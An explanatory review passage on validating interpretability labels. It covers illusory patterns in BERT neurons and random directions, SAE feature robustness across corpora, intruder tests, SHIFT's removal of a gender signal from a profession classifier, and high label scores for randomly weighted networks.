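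Two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any property that at least three of the sentences shared. Each set held the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not how the researchers had chosen its sentences.

| Type of set | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
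|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

People readily see patterns in random sentences. A single reader found one in 19 of 58 readings, or about a third, and most labels come from a single reader. Requiring two readers to find a pattern lowered the rate to 14%. The patterns in random sets were weaker, covering about five of the ten sentences on average, compared with about seven for neurons and random directions.

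The neurons' top examples clearly have more in common than random sentences do, but no more than the top examples of random directions. A coherent set of top examples is therefore no evidence that BERT uses a neuron to represent the concept in its label. The samples are small, so a real difference of up to about 20 percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. This figure is less reliable than the others. The per-corpus counts add up to 25, which suggests that the study counted each neuron once for every corpus in which annotators examined it, and that the average comes from far fewer than 25 neurons. One set could also contain several patterns. Some of the patterns were themselves nuisance variables, including "very long sentences", nested quotation marks and short fragments separated by commas.

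### Why a random direction has coherent top examples

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the geometry of BERT's vectors, the narrowness of each corpus, and annotators' mistakes. The geometry explains why even a random direction seems meaningful.

A sentence's score on a direction is the dot product $v \cdot x$ of the direction $v$, which has length 1, and the sentence's vector $x$. For any two sentences,

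$$|v \cdot x - v \cdot y| \le \|x - y\|,$$

so sentences whose vectors are close together get similar scores on every direction. BERT places similar sentences close together. If one question about a song scores very highly, other questions about songs probably will too.

Distant sentences can also get similar scores, but a random direction tends to keep clusters apart. In $d$ dimensions, the squared difference between two sentences' scores averages $\|x-y\|^2/d$ over all directions. Suppose a corpus has fifty clusters, and sentences in different clusters are typically ten times as far apart as sentences in the same cluster. With 768 dimensions, a random direction shrinks both distances by a factor of about 28, so the gaps between clusters usually remain about ten times as large as those within them. One cluster lies furthest along the direction and usually supplies most of the top ten. The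 reader sees ten similar sentences and labels the direction after them, even though the direction is random.

The clusters differ between corpora. A simple linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which of the four corpora a sentence came from using only the sentence's vector. The furthest cluster along a given direction may therefore be questions about songs in the Quora data but events with dates in the Wikipedia data.

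To test this account, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two distributions, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.0004), but both overlaps are very small. The results are better evidence that local clusters contribute to the patterns than that they are the main source, as the paper concludes.

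A few unusual sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But removing the most distant 10% of sentences did not eliminate the illusion. Annotators also differed in how many patterns they reported, from 0.56 to 1.6 per set.

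Some directions did keep a stable relation to the text across corpora. The researchers divided each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single corpus, this happened for 23 to 30% of neuron–word pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.6% of pairs rose steadily in all four corpora or fell steadily in all four, but that is still about 25 times what the single-corpus rates would give if the corpora were unrelated. The quotation mark changed steadily most often, followed by common words such as "can", "is" and "are". Frequent words probably ranked high partly because their counts are less noisy, and none of these symbols would make an interesting label.

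### The corpus as an unlisted nuisance variable

The problem fits the regression framework if the relation between activation and concept can differ by corpus. For a text in corpus $g$ with concept rating $c$, the activation is

$$z = a_g + b_g c + \text{error}.$$

The intercept $a_g$ lets the overall activation level differ between corpora, and the slope $b_g$ is how much the activation rises with the concept in each corpus. A label such as "questions about songs" implies a similar slope in every corpus, but someone who reads only Quora examples has evidence about only one slope. Adding the corpus as an ordinary control would adjust the intercepts but still assume a common slope, so a researcher has to estimate the slopes separately and compare them.

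A change in the top examples doesn't by itself show that a label is wrong. Novels contain few questions about the meaning of songs, so even a neuron that detected such questions would have other sentences in its top ten there. Comparing how strongly the sentences activate the neuron helps to test the label. If sentences about coats and pockets activate it as strongly as song questions do, then "song questions" is wrong or incomplete. If they activate it much less, the label may still be right, and the top examples from the novels may mean very little.

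Across all neurons and pairs of corpora, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten top examples from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any of the ten from the other. Merging two such corpora would hide the disagreement, because the merged top ten would come entirely from one of them. Listing each corpus's top examples separately, with their activations, is safer.

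*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) reduced the risk by taking prompts from the Pile, a large collection that includes code, books and academic writing. The paper studied neurons that promote a particular next word, and the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that activate those neurons. For each of 50 neuron–head pairs, the top prompts came from at least two parts of the Pile, and from 4.3 on average. This makes a shared pattern more convincing, though a set with nineteen prompts from one part and one from another would also count as coming from two.

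Neo and colleagues' procedure introduced a nuisance variable, prompt length. To make the prompts easier to read, they cut words from the beginning as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation. GPT-4, which wrote the labels, then sometimes attributed a head's activity to its prompts being longer. Some of these heads responded to a phrase that occurred twice, and the cutting had presumably kept both copies, which left those prompts longer.

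### Do SAE features change meaning too?

The BERT result may not apply directly to sparse autoencoders, for several reasons. The study used one vector per sentence, mostly from BERT's last layer, although an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same effect. Every sentence has a score on a BERT neuron, so there is always a top ten to read, whereas an SAE feature may not fire at all in a corpus that lacks its concept. Training also selects SAE directions for sparse activity, while random directions undergo no such selection.

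Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained an SAE on the vision model CLIP using images from ImageNet, then looked at the features' top images in other collections. If a new collection contained a feature's concept, the top images still showed it. If not, the feature's average activation was low, its top images made no sense, or both. A correctly labeled feature should behave this way, but the evidence is mostly selected examples that the researchers inspected themselves.

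Jiang and colleagues tested text labels on a larger scale. They took labels based on chatbot conversations and applied them unchanged to a thousand texts each from the Pile, biology abstracts and GPT-5's answers to users. A language model judged which texts matched each label, and the researchers compared its judgements with the features' activity. The resulting scores had a similar spread in all three collections, and the researchers describe the features as "fairly robust to different domains". However, they sampled 100 features that were active in more than 10% of the texts in each collection, and such common features are probably more general than most. Similar overall scores can also hide features that do well in one collection and badly in another.

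Other results are less reassuring. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) treats languages much as the BERT study treated corpora. Its labels had an average precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.64, meaning they missed about a third of the texts on which the features fired. The top examples came mainly from one or a few languages, so the labels described the activations in those languages and missed weaker ones in the rest. This failure is milder than neuron 221's because a label that is too narrow can still be right about the examples it covers.

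*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that detect whether a question is answerable. A few of the best ones also worked on unfamiliar datasets, in one case as well as a linear probe, but most did not. Combining features did not reliably help. In one dataset, questions were made unanswerable by pairing them with passages from similar items, so a feature could do well there by detecting the mismatch. Because the study searched for features that detect a known property, it is only indirect evidence about labels that people write from top examples.

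Tian and colleagues tested sensitivity on newly written texts, which are also a kind of second corpus. Eight features with label scores above 0.9 did not fire on any of them. For three of the eight, the researchers suspect that the new texts began with the key phrase and so lacked the words that come before it in real examples. If so, those three labels left out a dependence on context or position.

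A feature's failure to activate on a new corpus can also be misleading. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns that a feature may reject unfamiliar inputs while also detecting its concept poorly on familiar ones. It notes that training an SAE to reconstruct activations does not explicitly guarantee how its features behave on other data. None of these studies repeats the BERT design with SAE features, which would mean showing blinded readers the same features' top examples from several corpora. Together, the studies suggest that SAE features less commonly change meaning outright, and that labels too narrow for a new corpus are a real problem.

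### Reading more than the strongest examples

Blinding raters removes some bias but doesn't change which examples they see. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether a change to a language model's design made its neurons easier to interpret. Raters spent one or two minutes on each neuron, typically reading 20 passages on which it fired strongly, without knowing which design it came from. They marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The new design raised the share of neurons rated interpretable from about 35% to 60% in most of the models.

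The team later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about this measure, because top examples give no information about weaker activations. The study also had no random sets, so nobody knows how often these raters would have found a rule in unrelated passages. The 80% requirement probably made this less frequent, since patterns in the BERT study's random sets covered only about half the sentences on average.

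Sampling from the whole activation range shows where a label stops being accurate. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a feature for Arabic script in a small language model. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, compared with 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. The share was 98% at high activations and 25% where the feature was barely active. The label is still informative at 25%, which is almost 200 times the background rate, but it is wrong about most of those tokens. The researchers chose this feature partly because a computer can recognise Arabic characters, which let them measure these shares, but most labels have no such test.

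How a researcher divides a feature's activation range affects which examples readers see. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique, points out that Anthropic sampled examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation instead of deciles, which each contain a tenth of the activations. Suppose activations run from 0 to 10 and fall off exponentially, with a mean of 1. If a reader sees the same number of examples from each of ten equally wide intervals, half the examples will come from activations above 5, which make up 0.7% of the total. The lowest interval contains 63% of the activations but supplies a tenth of the examples. The critique suggests printing each interval's share of the activations beside its examples. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations affect the model's output more, which is a reason to use even spacing, but the resulting examples give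 a poor idea of what usually makes the feature fire.

### Finding the example that does not belong

An intruder test gives readers a task they can fail instead of asking whether they see a pattern. Chang and colleagues introduced a version in 2009 for topic models, which group words that tend to occur together. Participants had to find the word that did not belong. Paulo and Belrose (2026) adapted the test to SAE features in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. The reader sees five 32-token excerpts with some tokens highlighted and has to pick the one that does not activate the feature. Guessing is correct 20% of the time. The four activating excerpts all come from the same decile of the feature's activations, so the test can cover the whole range.

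The researchers took the test themselves on 105 features from a small language model. They were right 64% of the time overall and 78% in the highest deciles. Accuracy fell at weaker activations but stayed well above chance. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Scores for individual features are imprecise because people saw only about 10 to 20 tests for each. Someone guessing on ten tests has a 12% chance of getting at least four right.

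Paulo and Belrose also had a language model look for an intruder, an excerpt that activated the same feature as the others but at a different strength. When the other four excerpts came from the highest activation decile and the intruder came from the lowest, the model found the intruder 51% of the time. If a feature only detected whether one concept was present, strong and weak examples should have looked alike. Many features therefore respond at low activations to something different, or to a different degree of the same thing.

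The test uses no labels, so a badly worded one can't lower the score, but a high score also can't show which label is right. Neuron 221 would probably pass on Quora, where a reader could easily spot a visa question among four questions about songs. It would probably also pass on Wikipedia, with four dated events. Random directions in BERT should do well for the same reason. Automated label scores share this weakness, as Heap and colleagues found with random networks.

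Readers can spot a nuisance variable when it is visible in the examples, as people did when they removed a gender signal from a profession classifier, but examples from a single corpus can't show differences between corpora. A stricter intruder test would take the four activating excerpts from four different corpora and match the intruder to them in topic and format. Neuron 221's top examples would then include a song question, a dated event and someone reaching into a coat, and a reader would have little basis for identifying the intruder.

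## People removing a gender signal from a profession classifier

Annotators found patterns in BERT's random directions as readily as in its neurons, so a person's impression that a feature makes sense is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence when the person acts on it and someone checks the result on separate data. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested human judgments this way. They deliberately trained a classifier on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, then inspected the features it used and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. They call this method Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT).

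### How SHIFT works

The texts come from Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. The training data, called the ambiguous set, contained only male professors and female nurses. The test data, called the balanced set, contained equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The researchers ran each biography through a language model, averaged the activation vectors over all tokens, and trained a linear classifier on the averages. They did this with both Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B.

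SHIFT starts by finding the features that the classifier depends on. For a biography $x$ with the correct answer $y$, the classifier's loss is $m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x)$, where $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to that answer. The effect of feature $i$ is the change in loss when the researchers set its activation $f_i$ to zero:

$$\mathrm{IE}_i = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x).$$

Calculating each feature's effect exactly would need a separate run for every feature, so the researchers estimated it from the slope of the loss at ten points between the feature's real activation and zero. They added up each feature's effects over the tokens of a biography, averaged the totals over all biographies, and kept the features with large averages. This left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

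Next, a person reads each feature's top examples from a large general corpus, along with the words that the feature makes the model more likely to produce, and decides whether it is relevant to profession. The researchers kept a feature that fired on "RN" and "nurse". They removed one that fired on female-related words in women's biographies and that made the model more likely to produce "husband" and "née". They judged 55 of the 67 Pythia features and 43 of the 46 Gemma features to be irrelevant, and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same ambiguous biographies with those features still set to zero.

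The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced set. A classifier that ignores gender should match the person's gender about half the time. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
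| Remove random features | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Use similarity to 20 keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrain | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Remove neurons, using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Remove features, using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
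| Train on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The original Pythia classifier mostly detected gender. Its two accuracies imply that it classified about 99% of male professors and female nurses correctly, but misclassified about three quarters of female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT and retraining, it did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing features from Gemma left accuracy at 50% for one group, but retraining on the ambiguous set fixed this without restoring the gender signal.

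The keyword method also relies on a person's knowledge of the task. Its classifier uses only a biography's similarity to each of 20 words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". On Gemma it beat SHIFT until the researchers retrained SHIFT's classifier. They abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they couldn't interpret the neurons. Even when they used gender labels to choose which neurons to remove, the results were poor, because the neurons that carried information about gender also helped to identify profession.

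Two of the comparisons are weaker evidence of the reader's skill than they seem. A random feature from such large dictionaries rarely affects the classifier, so removing 55 of them was unlikely to change anything. The comparison with gender labels removes the same number of features from the same short list. Any two choices of 43 features out of 46 share at least 40, so the reader could hardly have done much worse. Removing 55 of the 67 Pythia features at random, or all 67, would test the reader's choices better.

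### What the reader adds

Profession and gender give the same label for every biography in the ambiguous set, so no one can tell from the set alone which one the classifier should follow. The person inspecting the features knows the classifier is meant to predict profession, and only that purpose makes gender the nuisance variable. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) also ran the procedure in reverse in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They removed profession features from a Gemma classifier that had mostly learned profession, and its best accuracy on gender rose from 64% to 83%.

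Human inspection also requires features that separate gender from profession, and the SAE provided them. Many of the 67 Pythia features detected gendered pronouns or names. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to rate the interpretability of features from 0 to 100. The features with the largest effects on this task averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for random SAE features and 36.0 for the neurons that mattered most to the same task. SHIFT therefore used unusually interpretable features. Still, a typical mistake among the raters was to describe a feature's subject, such as politics, and overlook its grammar, such as plural nouns.

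The top examples come from a general corpus in which women do all kinds of work, so a reader can see that a feature for "she" has nothing to do with nursing. SHIFT therefore uses unlabeled text that separates gender from profession. A reader might have recognized the feature from the ambiguous biographies alone, since a feature that fires only on "she" and "her" looks like a pronoun feature in any text. Those biographies couldn't rule out that the feature fires on "she" only when it refers to a nurse, but few people would consider that likely. Such alternatives would be harder to dismiss for subtler features.

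Deciding whether to remove a feature is also easier than writing an accurate label. The labels "women", "female pronouns" and "the word she" differ, but all lead to the same decision. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, make this kind of judgement instead of a person. They adjusted its instructions using 60 features they had rated by hand. Its agreement with their ratings was then moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It tended to miss real relations between features and concepts.

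### Deleting the words instead

A post from March 2025, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, reports that a much simpler method does about as well as SHIFT with retraining. The researchers deleted pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the ambiguous biographies and trained a linear classifier on Pythia's activations for the remaining text. Using layer 1 activations, the classifier reached 93.7% on profession and 89.2% for the worst group. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, word deletion reached only 86.5%.

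The post also shows that SHIFT depended heavily on single words. Ten of the 55 removed features came from an SAE on Pythia's embeddings, which represent each token before the model combines it with its neighbours. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% for the worst group. Removing all 55 gave 88.5% overall. Karvonen and colleagues had already found similar accuracies, 86% after removing only the embedding features and 88% after removing the full set. They reached 90% with a single SAE of a newer type at layer 4, so the embedding features aren't essential, though features from later layers can also follow individual words.

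The nuisance variable in this task was known in advance and visible in single words. Anyone who suspected that the classifier relied on gender could have listed the words to delete without looking inside the model. SHIFT did remove the gender signal, but the task can't show that reading features works better than making such a list.

Samuel Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, accepted the criticism. In a reply to the post, Marks distinguished the claim that SHIFT works as intended, which the experiment supports, from the claim that it outperforms simple alternatives, which the word deletion result refutes. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (2025), Marks worries that SHIFT may be "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task on which it works and deletion fails. Marks also concedes that collecting data in which gender and profession vary separately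 would work better than SHIFT.

Marks still defends the method for cases where nobody can collect such data. For example, a model might give either the answer it represents as correct or the answer it predicts the user will consider correct. If the two answers match throughout training, nobody can tell from the training data which one the model is giving, and deleting a list of words wouldn't help. Another commenter doubted that this problem would arise often if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

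According to the reply to the post, one advantage of SHIFT is that reading features can reveal a nuisance variable, whereas word deletion requires someone to have noticed the problem first. But in another discussion that month, Marks was not sure that interpretability had helped to discover the gender correlation, and considered removing it the more impressive result. The experiment can't show whether reading features can reveal a nuisance variable, because the researchers who read them had built the ambiguous set themselves and knew that gender was the nuisance variable.

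### Readers who do not know what to look for

Several user studies have tested people without that knowledge. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to depend on a planted signal, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as flawed if adding the signal to an ordinary image moved the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

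They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants knew there might be spurious signals. Depending on the condition, participants saw a heat map of important pixels, scores for how much named concepts affected the prediction, the training images that had most influenced it, or no explanation. The table gives median ratings, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely".

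| Explanation | Sound classifier, not warned | Sound classifier, warned | Flawed classifier, not warned | Flawed classifier, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating of flawed classifiers from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change, but only to neutral. With a warning, only the people who saw concept scores rejected the flawed classifiers. Those scores cover only the concepts chosen for testing. In a separate analysis, when the planted signal was not one of those concepts, the scores for the others gave no detectable sign of a flaw. The warning also lowered the median rating of sound classifiers from 4 to 3 among people who saw concept scores or no explanation.

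Heat maps also often highlighted the planted tag even when the classifier ignored it, so a reader who knew about the tag could wrongly blame it. Someone reading a feature's top examples could make the same mistake by blaming a visible property that doesn't drive the feature.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, using a computed measure to argue that some explanations may reveal signals nobody has named. However, people may miss a difference between explanations even when a computer can measure it.

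People also did poorly with simple synthetic pictures. In *Two4Two* (2021), 30 participants looked at a classifier's results on computer-generated figures and judged which properties it was using. Of these participants, 83% confirmed the intended cue, the position of the arms, but only 43% identified a colour bias and 47% a rotation bias. Between 10 and 17% wrongly accepted properties that had no effect, so the participants did learn something from the examples. The follow-up study, *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), tested more elaborate explanations. Participants couldn't identify the relevant properties from concepts that an algorithm had discovered, a task close to labelling unsupervised features. Images altered to show what would change the prediction did not help significantly more than a simple display based on the model's outputs.

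More explanation can increase people's trust in a discriminatory model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Each participant reviewed eight candidates and saw one of three levels of explanation. Those who saw the most explanation agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with about 70% for the others, and trusted it more than those who saw the least. Only three participants partly worked out what the model used, and none fully did. The researchers deliberately left out the measures that would have exposed the model, so the study shows how easily accurate but irrelevant details can reassure people. It does not test how people respond to a fair explanation.

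None of these participants were reading SAE features, and many had little or no technical experience. Specialists reading features have found a nuisance variable they weren't looking for. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the data and found that the harmful requests were all instructions, while the harmless set also contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before continuing.

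They doubt that they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, but point out that other researchers found similar flaws by reading a linear probe's top examples. Reading examples may therefore have mattered more than using SAEs. It helped that a question mark is easy to see and that the feature isolated it. A difference in average length would have been much harder to spot in short excerpts.

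### Measuring what the reader proposes

Once a reader has suggested question marks or gendered words, someone still has to measure how much they matter. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers by using examples in which the suspected cue and the correct answer disagree. If the cue goes with answer $k$, the method computes

$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat y = k \mid \text{cue present},\ y \ne k),$$

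where $y$ is the correct answer and $\hat y$ is the classifier's prediction. It then tests whether this rate is higher than the rate at which the classifier predicts $k$ when the cue is absent.

The balanced biographies allow the same comparison for the original Pythia classifier, with being a woman as the cue and "nurse" as the answer. The classifier called about 75% of female professors nurses, but at most 1 or 2% of male professors. That difference measures how strongly gender affected its predictions. The ambiguous set contains no female professors, so $r_{\text{present}}$ can't be calculated from it, however carefully someone reads the 67 features. SHIFT estimates each feature's effect on the loss, but only the reader's label connects that effect to gender.

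Human inspection is most useful for proposing nuisance variables that nobody has listed, especially ones visible in individual examples. It can also be enough for removing a known nuisance variable, if the features keep that variable separate from the intended concept. Measuring how much of a feature or prediction the nuisance variable explains requires data in which it and the intended concept vary separately.

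## Good label scores from random networks and random dictionaries

When gender and profession vary separately in the data, researchers can tell which of the two a feature tracks, but not whether the network had to learn anything to produce the feature. To measure what training contributes, they repeat the labelling procedure on a network with random weights, or with an SAE that has random parts, and compare the label scores.

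### Randomising the network's weights

Heap and colleagues used Pythia models of five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on several layers of five versions of each model. The versions differ in their embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) and in their other weights.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
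| Randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, with the same mean and variance as each learned weight matrix |
| Randomised throughout | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned ones | Random, as above |
| Step 0 | The model's starting values, before any training | The model's starting values |
| Control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Learned |

In every version except the control, a given token always enters the network as the same vector. In the control, a token such as "dog" gets a different random vector each time it appears, so the activations contain no consistent information about the text. Labels for the control should therefore do no better than chance, so it can be used to check that the scoring procedure can give poor scores.

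The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote the labels and was also the scorer in the fuzzing test, where it judged whether each passage had the right tokens highlighted. The score is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly highlighted passage above an incorrectly highlighted one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Randomised versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and randomised versions was narrower in larger models. Detection scores overlapped similarly, and training the SAEs on ten times as much text made little difference in the two models where the researchers tried it. The label scores also depended little on the quality of the SAE. On the model with 1 billion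 parameters, a much smaller SAE with four active features per token reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but its labels scored about as well.

A little algebra suggests why a random network has features that anyone can label. Suppose that an input vector $x$ is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A layer that multiplies the input by random weights $W$ produces

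$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ is the same, so an SAE can still find a feature that is active whenever a particular token appears. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that a random network with a nonlinear function could preserve this sparse structure or even sharpen it, but they did not establish whether preservation or sharpening explains the Pythia results. Both explanations require each token to have a consistent vector, and tokens in the control do not.

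### Counting the tokens behind a feature

Heap and colleagues expected the features of random networks to be simpler than those of trained ones, so they measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. For a feature's top examples, they added up its activation on each token $t$ in the vocabulary and divided by the total to get a share $p_t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

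Entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token, and it rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. In trained networks, average entropy increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so even in late layers their features still activated mostly on one or a few tokens.

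The researchers published two randomly sampled features for each layer they studied in the largest model. The entropies appear to be rescaled, since they stay below 1 even for features that fire on many tokens. The eight features from layers 16 to 28 have the following averages.

| Version | Average label score | Average token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | 0.90 | 0.07 |
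| Randomised throughout | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Eight features per version is a tiny sample, but it shows why both measures are necessary. Label scores don't distinguish the trained network from the random ones, which score at least as well, and entropy doesn't distinguish it from the control, whose features are spread over just as many tokens. Across the full sample, only the trained network had features that responded to many tokens and still had accurate labels. One of them, in layer 20, fired on parts of celebrities' names, such as Angelina Jolie and Lena Dunham. Its entropy was 0.64, and it was labeled as responding to segments of personal names, a label that scored 0.90. In the random networks, labels generally scored worse the more tokens a feature responded to.

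High scores can therefore be a sign of simple features. One feature from a random network fires on the ampersand, and its label scored a perfect 1.00. A feature from the trained network fires on "Procter", "P&G" and other pieces of the name Procter & Gamble. This pattern is more interesting, but the labeller missed it and wrote "Short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", which scored 0.71. A commenter in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, had explained the random networks' scores in much the same way, saying that "activates on this token" is the easiest hypothesis for a language model to predict. Trained networks have such features too. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examined 3.5 million features from five models and found that those tied to one word and its variants were concentrated in the first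 layer.

Some of the published labels do not fit the examples beside them. One feature of a random network has the label "Polite expressions of gratitude", with a score of 0.95, but all five of its examples contain the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "parcourez". Another has a label about the token "ol", with a score of 0.93, but its examples are words such as "haunted" and "undaunted". The labeller may have been given different examples from the ones printed. The scorer may also not have needed the label. If it is given several passages at once and the correct ones all highlight the same fragment, the repetition alone could be enough to identify them. Scoring the same passages with another feature's label would test this.

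Token entropy is a rough measure of abstractness. A feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" has zero entropy, even though it depends on context. A feature that fires on five unrelated words has higher entropy but isn't more abstract. Treating the token as a categorical nuisance variable would be more informative. Eta squared, computed on held-out text over all tokens instead of only the top examples, would give the share of a feature's variance that the current token explains. The "stop" feature would score below 1, because the same token sometimes activates it and sometimes doesn't.

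### An accurate label for something the model never learned

The feature does fire on ampersands, so its label is correct and predicts its activations well. But the layers that processed the ampersand had random weights. Only the embeddings in that version were trained, and even trained embeddings are not necessary for a high score. In the version randomised throughout, one feature fired on the word "vegetables", and its label scored 0.96. Such features exist because a token occurs in the text and always has the same embedding.

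Despite these results, a high score is still evidence that a label predicts when its feature fires. But the score alone doesn't show that the network has learned the concept or uses it in its computation, although people often infer this from high scores. The distinction matters when auditing a model for dangerous knowledge, which requires knowing what the model learned, but not when searching documents for ampersands, where the feature is useful whatever network it came from.

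Heap and colleagues write that they do not claim SAEs capture no more from trained networks than from random ones. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, but the current title concerns only the metrics.

### Comparisons in which training did matter

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had already trained an SAE on a version of their one-layer language model with random weights. Many of the resulting features fired on single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not sensibly interpret them. They concluded that training had created a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. Automated scores also separated their trained and random models, which is consistent with the larger gap that Heap and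 colleagues found in small Pythia models.

Heap and colleagues note that Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its concepts often correspond to rare words, so a feature for a rare word looks meaningful even without training. A knight fork, by contrast, depends on the positions of several pieces, and no single symbol in the game's record identifies one. If this is right, the random baseline matters most for concepts that particular words identify.

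*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, replies directly to Heap and colleagues. It compares SAEs trained on one layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using either the trained weights or the step-0 weights. The trained network's SAEs did much better on sparse probing, which tests how well a few features can identify a known concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. Their label scores were only slightly higher. *SAEBench* suggests that the two studies' results may differ partly because it used detection instead of fuzzing, but Heap and colleagues also found overlapping detection scores for this model.

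As a baseline for the sparse probing result, a classifier using the random network's full activations was right 84% of the time, compared with 94% for one using the trained network's. The words alone were therefore enough to get most answers right, so a probing score of 84% would not be evidence of learning.

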